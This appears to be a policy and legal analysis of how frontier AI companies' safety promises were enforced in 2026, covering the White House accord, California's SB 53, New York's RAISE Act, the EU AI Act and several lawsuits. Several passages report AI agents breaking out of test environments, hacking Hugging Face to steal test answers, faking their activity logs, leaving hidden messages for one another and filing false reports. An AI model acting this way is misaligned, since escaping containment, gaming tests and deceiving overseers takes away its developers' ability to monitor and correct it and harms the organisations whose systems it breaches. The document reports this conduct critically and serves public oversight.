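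### Washington holds back two companies' models

In mid-2026 the Trump administration went beyond threats and intervened twice in about five weeks to restrict or delay new models because of fears about cyberattacks. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that it acted first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This is the clearest case of a government changing what frontier developers did. Because the administration acted on particular models that were ready or nearly ready for release, it could affect the companies immediately and without a vote in Congress.

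We don't know how much the companies would have held back by themselves. OpenAI's safety framework already treated hacking ability as a danger that could require stronger safeguards before release, so the company might have delayed GPT-5.6 for a while anyway. The interventions also weren't a way of enforcing the companies' promises. Officials acted on their own worries about cyberattacks, and they could have done the same to a company that had kept every commitment it had made. (The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year, over the limits that the company set on military uses, shows that officials can also press a company to relax its restrictions.)

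During the same five weeks, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards, certify companies and restrict access to models that were too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power it should have:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a federal agency that could block a release, modelled on the one that regulates American aviation.
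- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. It would begin with voluntary reviews.
- Altman proposed an international forum similar to the UN's nuclear agency, which would use access to models and markets as leverage.

According to The Next Web, the timing was not a coincidence. A company that expects officials to interfere unpredictably may prefer a law that tells it what to do. Suppose a legally required review would delay each model, costing the developer $60 million. Also suppose that without the law, there is a 30% chance that officials will intervene just before a launch, when customers are waiting and a delay would cost $250 million. The expected cost without the law is then $75 million, so the developer is better off with the review.

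This explanation fits Altman best, given what he had told the Senate about government approval the year before. It fits Amodei less well because Anthropic had published its case for regulation in 2024.

The administration then tried to make its approach more predictable. On 4 August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and the meeting produced a new voluntary framework for frontier models. But the administration kept the rules private, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about that. Private rules can still influence the companies that have seen them, especially those that have recently had a release delayed. They do little about holdouts, because a company that wasn't at the meeting doesn't know what officials expect, and outsiders can't tell which companies are falling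 short.

### The Hugging Face incident

By the time of the August meeting, companies had a more immediate problem than regulation. OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, and OpenAI was explaining how the agents had coordinated. Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, Mascellino writes. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment.

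Duball says the Hugging Face hack set off a new push for safety. Over the weekend of 12–13 September, several company leaders called for regulation or for slower development of frontier models. Amodei was the most outspoken. Their warnings met what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) called "political intransigence" in Washington.

The leaders also agreed less than they seemed to. According to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, OpenAI was the most enthusiastic supporter of talks on a bipartisan bill in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with the companies.

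By then companies had several reasons to be more careful. OpenAI faced a class action in California over the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and warned investors in its prospectus that it might face unpredictable legal claims. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. This was a day before it signed anything at the White House, so the agreement reached there can't have been the reason. Altman said OpenAI would also delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

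### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed the White House accord, a single page of text, on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence", but several outlets call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

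The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of checks:

1. **Controls:** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This includes the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that models don't hack into systems.
2. **An internal team:** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
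3. **An outside auditor or evaluator:** Somebody independent assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from the company's own teams and from the auditor, and see that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The text sets no penalty and originally had no deadlines, but it says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

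The checks are more useful than most of what companies promised in 2023, because somebody other than the developer's safety staff has to look at the controls. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to tell the government or the public about a failure. A company could receive a damning audit, do nothing, and face no consequences unless the report leaked.

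Companies also had little reason to fear a federal law if they refused. On the same day, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology. When reporters asked why he trusted technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Johnson told reporters that Congress would keep deliberating, but he didn't commit to any legislation.

The accord began with one of the companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started thinking about it the week before at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, where he sat next to Johnson. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg discussed the idea with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. Huang gathered support for it, and administration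 officials helped with the text.

Zuckerberg may still have felt pressure. He may have wanted to head off a law before Congress became more interested in one, or to give the administration an alternative to delaying releases. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a company that expects harder bargaining later takes an early, modest step like this. But the accord would also make sense if he only wanted to reassure a public alarmed by the hacking incidents. Meta declined to comment on how the accord came about.

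Much of the accord was already normal practice for at least some signatories. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic, for example, had already let METR review its risk reports. The accord would change more at a company that had no outside evaluator, but its terms are the same for all six signatories.

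### A pledge that everyone could sign

Zuckerberg described the accord as one "that the whole industry could come to". That breadth helps to get signatures, but it makes the accord useless for finding holdouts. If every invited company can sign without changing much, the list of signatories doesn't separate careful developers from careless ones. When Meta refused the EU code, by contrast, legislators could see that it objected to something its rivals had accepted. Manzini's "toughest firm principle" predicts that the most reluctant company will largely set the terms of a joint agreement, and Meta wrote the first draft of the accord.

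Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Both companies signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call two months later, so their absence from the accord alone doesn't make them holdouts on safety. Still, nobody seems to have publicly asked them to explain why they didn't sign, which suggests that refusing the accord has few consequences.

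The accord also gave politicians something to cite in place of a law. Johnson praised it as a "statement of principles" instead of describing the legislation he wanted. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start.

Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, said that the meeting could show legislators which self-imposed rules companies could accept, perhaps leading to a form of certification. Supporters of the holdout argument hope for this outcome, while its critics predict reactions like Johnson's. Opinion outside government was also split. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a path towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability,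 regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

### Senator Warner's bill

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make some of this mandatory. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security rules. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

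Under the accord, if the developer had a month of testing left, its auditor might tell the directors that the work was unfinished, and they might decide to release the model anyway. Under Warner's bill, a government body would have had the model for 45 days and could compare the company's testing with a standard that the company didn't write.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill immediately if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the request. We can't infer from one objection how many senators would have voted for the bill. The accord's published text can't have caused the objection, because the White House released it later that day.

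Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He was working with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on his own bill about catastrophic risks.

In an article published that day, another Republican, Josh Hawley, called for mandatory testing before release. Warner said every senator he had talked to thought Congress needed to act. A federal law was therefore possible, but Trump still opposed legislation, so companies would have been right to think a law wouldn't come soon.

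Brian Schatz, a Democrat who sponsored the bill with Warner, doubted that companies planning enormous share sales would put safety ahead of their shareholders' profits. Share sales can also make companies more careful, since investors dislike lawsuits and OpenAI had delayed its own sale. But a company worried about investors may work harder to avoid visible accidents than to prevent a rare catastrophe.

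### What the signatories have done since

Trump's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, began work within two weeks. Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). On 15 October the task force adopted its charter and asked a council of presidential science advisers for a report on AI risks, which will cover cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models. The task force has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

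Congress has more proposals to consider as well. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating.

On 3 December the task force and the six signatories met and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, which come from a White House statement. The right-hand column below covers how an outsider could tell whether a company had done what it promised.

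| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team and its powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether it has announced them, and how specific they are |
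| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless it publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check progress | Very little, and a company that only tried to arrange the meeting has kept its word |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The meeting does so in one way, because a company that has named no auditor by January will have missed a public deadline. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December, keep its promise, and release several models before the first audit was complete.

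Officials did at least go back to the companies two months later and ask for dates, which doesn't seem to have happened when signatories missed the Seoul deadline. Regular meetings with the task force might help, as Short and Toffel found close monitoring did, though factory inspectors can see much more than officials who ask companies for progress reports.

### Did companies follow the threats?

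Companies didn't clearly do less when threats faded. Some published their first frameworks just after Trump revoked Biden's order, and the British institute kept its access after Labour's bill stalled. But both kinds of promise were fairly easy to keep, so they are a poor test of whether threats work. A threat matters most when safety requires a major sacrifice, such as pausing development.

Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in February 2026, more than a year after the federal threat had gone, and partly blamed the political climate. Its stated concern was about its rivals, which it needed the government to bind. A threat aimed at Anthropic alone wouldn't have done that, so the promise may not have failed simply because the threat behind it had disappeared, although the timing makes it look that way.

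The mid-2026 interventions are better evidence that governments can change what companies do. In those cases, unlike with the other threats, officials named particular models, acted before or around the time of release, and could see whether the company complied. A threatened law has none of these features unless somebody is already watching each release.

September 2026 is harder to interpret because several things could each have made the companies more cautious: hacked systems, a lawsuit, nervous investors and an administration that had recently held back two releases, either their own or their rivals'. The accord's deadlines may provide a cleaner test, since the companies set them after the worst of the alarm, when no federal law was close to passing. If all six companies have hired auditors by January and let them do serious work, official attention may be enough to get this kind of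 promise kept. If some miss the dates and the task force does nothing, the accord will have failed as the Seoul commitments did.

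## Which laws turn a company's own promise into a legal duty?

A company doesn't break the law by missing one of the White House accord's deadlines, but it may break several laws if it falsely announces that it has hired an auditor. California and New York have laws that deal directly with safety frameworks, and the EU's AI Act sets duties that a company can meet by following a voluntary code. Older laws against misleading consumers and investors cover AI companies like any other business. An agreement with two attorneys general applies only to OpenAI.

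### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers based on their size, whatever they have promised. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

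The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and its protection of model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be.

The law also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law therefore doesn't cover promises to label AI-generated images or study bias.

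When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

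Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Developers with less revenue have some of the same duties, such as reporting incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

California's law covers some holdouts but may miss others. Meta refused to sign the EU code, but it is almost certainly large enough that California requires it to have a framework. Of the eight companies that seem to have missed the Seoul deadline, several probably earn too little for the law to require one. IBM and Samsung earn enough, but may never have trained a large enough model.

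### From a broken framework to a fine

Take the developer with a month of outside testing left to do. Suppose that its framework promises four weeks of such testing before every release, and it releases the model without any. A penalty could follow like this:

1. The company breaks SB 53 when it releases the model, because it hasn't complied with its own framework.
2. It has to publish a report on the model. If the report honestly says that no outsiders tested it, anyone can compare that with the framework. If the report says the testing was complete, the company has probably committed a second violation by making a false statement.
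3. An employee who works on these risks can tell the attorney general what happened, and the law forbids the company to retaliate.
4. The attorney general sues, and a court decides whether the company broke the law and how much it should pay.

Two violations would cost the company at most $2 million, while the testing would have cost $30 million. With a one in five chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be only $400,000. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might find more than two, but it would have to find over 30 for the fines to exceed the cost of the testing.

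A company that considers only the fine would therefore skip the testing. SB 53 may still change its decision, because a court's finding that it had broken its own safety policy would be useful to rivals, customers choosing a supplier and anyone else who wanted to sue.

SB 53 also lets the company change its framework before the release if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

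### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. Midas said OpenAI's framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against behaviour like deception or hiding their abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

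OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and it didn't think this one could. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Midas thought OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the case embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company. He summarized the requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

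The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it doesn't seem to have brought a case over the model. If it had, a court would have had to decide what the sentence in OpenAI's framework meant. The good-faith exemption might not have helped OpenAI, since it covers misleading statements and not a failure to follow the framework. But vague wording is a useful defence, and each company chooses the wording of its own framework.

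OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July was a much bigger test of the law, and state officials decided that its reporting rules didn't cover the hack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that AI agents left secret messages for each other, faked parts of their activity logs and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to a test. About 700 agents joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

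Most of SB 53's definition didn't apply because it covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. But the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Faking activity logs sounds a lot like that.

The definition excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, but it hadn't told them to leave the test environment or break into another company, as KQED points out. So there is a reasonable argument that OpenAI should have reported the hack, if the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's view was an official's reading of the law, and no court has ruled on it.

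In practice, the public learned about the hack from the two companies. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argue that the incident shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. OpenAI let outside investigators in, but they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked and could study only 18 days of activity. OpenAI could set those limits because SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit.

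By August, even OpenAI wanted California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

One episode looks more like compliance. Less than a month after accidentally hacking another company, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security, another Fortune article (2026) reported. If its framework required that security, continuing without it would have risked breaking SB 53. But the hack gave OpenAI plenty of other reasons to pause.

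### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than California's SB 53. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version closely follows SB 53.

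The law covers companies above a similar size threshold, whether or not they have made any promises. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it and send regulators confidential summaries of catastrophic risks, normally every three months.

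The two states' laws differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days. Both require a warning within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and read what they submit.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that repeatedly skipped its tests could therefore pay more than in California, though $3 million is still only a tenth of the cost of the month's testing in the example. Nobody can test the law until January, but its faster deadline wouldn't have brought the Hugging Face hack to light if New York's officials had read their definition of a critical incident the way California's officials read theirs.

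### How the EU treats companies that don't sign

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and however little it earns. These companies must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

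Signing the code of practice changes only how a company proves that it has met these duties. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that hasn't signed has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company outside the code might compare its own measures with the code's and explain how any that differ still meet the Act's requirements. The guidelines also warn these companies to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the code.

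Meta therefore has to explain more than its rivals do, but it also has more freedom. Suppose Meta and a signatory each release a model that only their own staff have tested. The signatory will have trouble justifying this, because the code generally requires independent outside testers as well. The Act requires testing but doesn't say that outsiders must do it, so Meta could argue that its own staff had done enough. It would have to convince the AI Office, without knowing in advance whether it could.

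xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, can rely on the code for its safety duties. For transparency and copyright, it has to show compliance in its own way, as Meta does.

The extra scrutiny and uncertainty evidently weren't enough to make Meta sign, perhaps because it valued the freedom more than avoiding them. But Meta still has to test its models and reduce their risks, which matters more for safety than whether it signs.

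The EU's maximum fine is also far larger than California's or New York's. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, it is €600 million. Even a one-in-ten chance of the full fine would be enough to make the hurried developer finish its testing. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost it more than the fine.

The AI Office doesn't seem to have fined anyone since its powers began in August 2026, but it can fine a company just for answering its information requests incorrectly. Models on the market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027, so the first dispute over what a company that hasn't signed the code must prove will probably concern a newer model.

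### Misleading the public

The United States has no federal law that requires AI companies to keep their safety promises, but the FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

An FTC order can turn a company's voluntary promise into a legal duty with a penalty, as happened with Facebook's promise about privacy. Facebook had told users they could keep their information private, and the FTC accused it of breaking that promise. Facebook settled in 2011 by accepting an order that required it to stop misleading users and to have regular outside audits. The FTC later accused it of violating the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

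The process took eight years, in which time an AI developer could release many models. It took that long because the FTC usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives people. The agency has to obtain an order and then find that the company has broken it.

A specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one. If a company says "Outside experts test every model before we release it" and skips the tests, it has misled anyone who relied on that factual claim. "We are committed to safety" is harder to disprove. Pao and colleagues note that courts often treat such general statements as puffery, or boasting that no sensible person would rely on. The loose wording of the White House and Seoul commitments thus protects companies in court as well as in public argument.

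CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded documents from both companies on incidents and safeguards, in an investigation into possible consumer protection violations. The FTC hasn't announced any charges, but a subpoena is useful even without them because it lets officials see internal records that a company has never published.

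### California and other states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further and sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and is also trying to make Sam Altman personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common. They mainly allege that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice, so we can't learn much from these lawsuits about promises to prevent catastrophes.

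California's case does concern such promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, the day Trump signed the accord (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that OpenAI instead failed to follow its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI hasn't yet had to answer these allegations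 in court.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had found, and he pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other companies did have the same problem, that wouldn't make OpenAI's assurances true, though it might mean that several of them gave the public similar assurances.

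The complaint's title cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but not SB 53. The case could still involve SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets the attorney general base a claim on a breach of almost any other law. It also bans unfair and fraudulent practices, so he can sue over a misleading statement that has nothing to do with a safety framework.

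The size of the penalties depends on how a court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, a defendant would owe only $200,000. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading documents a company sent out. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

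An injunction might matter more than the money. If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to secure its test environments and monitor its agents in a specified way. OpenAI would have a precise duty, and the court could punish it for contempt if it disobeyed. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

The nuisance claim depends on whether OpenAI's conduct endangered the public, so it would work equally well against a developer that had said nothing about safety. A deception claim wouldn't work against that developer, because it has misled nobody.

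### The campaigners' lawsuit

Four days before California sued, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on that law, but the plaintiffs don't need to show that a company broke a safety promise. They quote the companies' leaders on the dangers. Dario Amodei, for example, put the chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. The plaintiffs argue that companies that believe this and have no reliable way to control their models shouldn't be building them. They also list incidents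 since the Hugging Face hack, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

The case faces a difficulty that Bonta's doesn't, because private parties can use this law only if they have lost money or property through the practice they complain about. An organisation can sometimes count staff time spent responding to a threat to its work, as California's Supreme Court allowed in 2023, but the companies will probably dispute this. A judge may also be reluctant to halt a whole industry's research under a general law on business practices.

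Even if the plaintiffs won, they wouldn't make any particular promise enforceable. They treat the five companies alike, with no exemption for leaders, although Anthropic has published far more about its safety work than some of the others.

### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is registered, could therefore review its 2025 plan to restructure so that investors could hold ordinary shares. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* quotes the letter in which they told OpenAI's board that the plan was "subject to review".

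The California and Delaware attorneys general used this power to ask for more than financial safeguards. In September 2025, after news reports linked chatbots to several suicides, they told OpenAI's board that safety was part of the company's charitable mission and that it would be "required and enforced by our respective offices", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

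The two officials let the restructuring go ahead that October. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California that required security commitments, including a committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee can stop a release. OpenAI already had such a committee, but before the agreement the company could have abolished it.

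This is one of the clearest cases of a government using a threat to make a voluntary practice binding. The attorneys general could oppose a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted, and they could do so without a legislature. They also put the terms in writing before giving up their leverage. By contrast, the White House announced commitments in July 2023 that the next administration had no legal means of enforcing.

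But the agreement binds only OpenAI. No attorney general has the same power over Meta or Google, which aren't charities and didn't need permission to restructure. The agreement also sets no fixed fine. If OpenAI broke it, an attorney general would have to ask a court to enforce it.

The Hugging Face hack may also have exposed a gap in oversight. The agents were running on experimental models inside OpenAI's research systems, and a committee that reviews models when they are nearly ready for release could easily miss what happens in earlier experiments. Bonta said his office had been involved from the start, and his existing relationship with OpenAI may have made that easier. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI kept the agreement.

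### Promises to investors

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, which gave many more people a right to sue if it misleads them. American securities law bans companies from making false or misleading statements that matter to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek fines, and investors can sue for the money they lost. Unlisted companies also have to tell their investors the truth, but a listed company has many more shareholders, who can use its public share price to calculate their losses.

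Investors who buy shares in an offering can usually recover losses caused by a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a company says in those documents that it tests every model before release, and its shares fall by $10 when newspapers reveal that it doesn't. If investors bought 100 million shares in the offering, they could claim up to $1 billion, far more than any fine under SB 53.

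No court seems to have decided such a case about a frontier developer's safety framework. The best guide is a self-driving car lawsuit that Pao and colleagues describe. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let important parts of their case continue.

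The judge let investors sue over Cruise's claim that its cars had "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering body has defined Level 4, so a court can check whether the cars met the definition. Investors couldn't sue over the description "fully driverless", because they would have understood it to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel.

AI companies also use technical labels. If Anthropic tells investors that a model has the safeguards of its third AI Safety Level, a court could look up what that level requires. The comparison isn't perfect, since Anthropic wrote the definition and can change it. But California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them, so investors could compare what a company told them with a written standard.

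The judge also compared Cruise's public statements with what it had to tell regulators about the accident. Pao and colleagues expect courts to use AI companies' incident reports in the same way. California keeps those reports out of public records, but investors who sue may still get hold of them. A Connecticut law requires large frontier developers to give their directors quarterly summaries of employees' reports about catastrophic risk, and investors will be able to ask for those too. If directors had read about a danger that the company publicly denied, investors could more easily prove that the denial was dishonest.

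Lawsuits of this kind are still rare. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, most of which were probably unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Securities law is seriously limited as a way to enforce safety promises because it protects shareholders, not the public. A company can avoid liability by admitting that its models are dangerous. The campaigners point out in their complaint that Anthropic's offering documents warn that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. An investor who read that warning would struggle to claim later that the company hadn't disclosed the risk. If a company broke a safety promise but its share price didn't fall, its shareholders would have no loss to recover, however much danger it had created for everyone else.

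### The six routes compared

Only the laws in the first three rows can require a company to do safety work because of the models it builds, without anyone having to show that it misled or endangered people.

| Route | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it | Penalty | Does it reach firms that promised nothing? | Test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a very large model and earning over $500 million a year | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if they are large enough | One public accusation, but no known penalty |
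| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Yes, if they are large enough | None, as it starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but firms outside the code must prove compliance in their own way | Requests for information since August 2026 |
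| Deception and unfair-practice law | Misleading the public or treating it unfairly | The FTC, state attorneys general and some private parties | Court orders and repayments, plus $2,500 per violation in California | Not for deception, but claims of unfairness or nuisance can | California's case and several others are waiting for a decision |
| OpenAI's agreement | Signing it in return for approval of the restructuring | The attorney general, through the courts | No fixed fine | No, it binds only OpenAI | An investigation of the Hugging Face hack, but no ruling |
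| Securities law | Telling investors something false or misleading that matters to them | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | Fines and compensation for losses | Only if they mislead investors in some other way | The Cruise case, but no ruling on a frontier developer's framework |

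## Does turning leaders' practice into law protect the leaders or weaken the promises?

California and New York wrote much of the leading companies' own practice into law, which is what supporters of the holdout argument wanted. Critics worry that leaders will use such laws to burden smaller competitors, or that the rules will require too little and stay that way. Companies may also promise less if the law enforces their promises.

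### Raising rivals' costs

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or the biggest firms in it, gets rules that serve its own interests at the public's expense. A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that raising competitors' costs can work better than a price war, in which the large firm loses money faster than its smaller rival.

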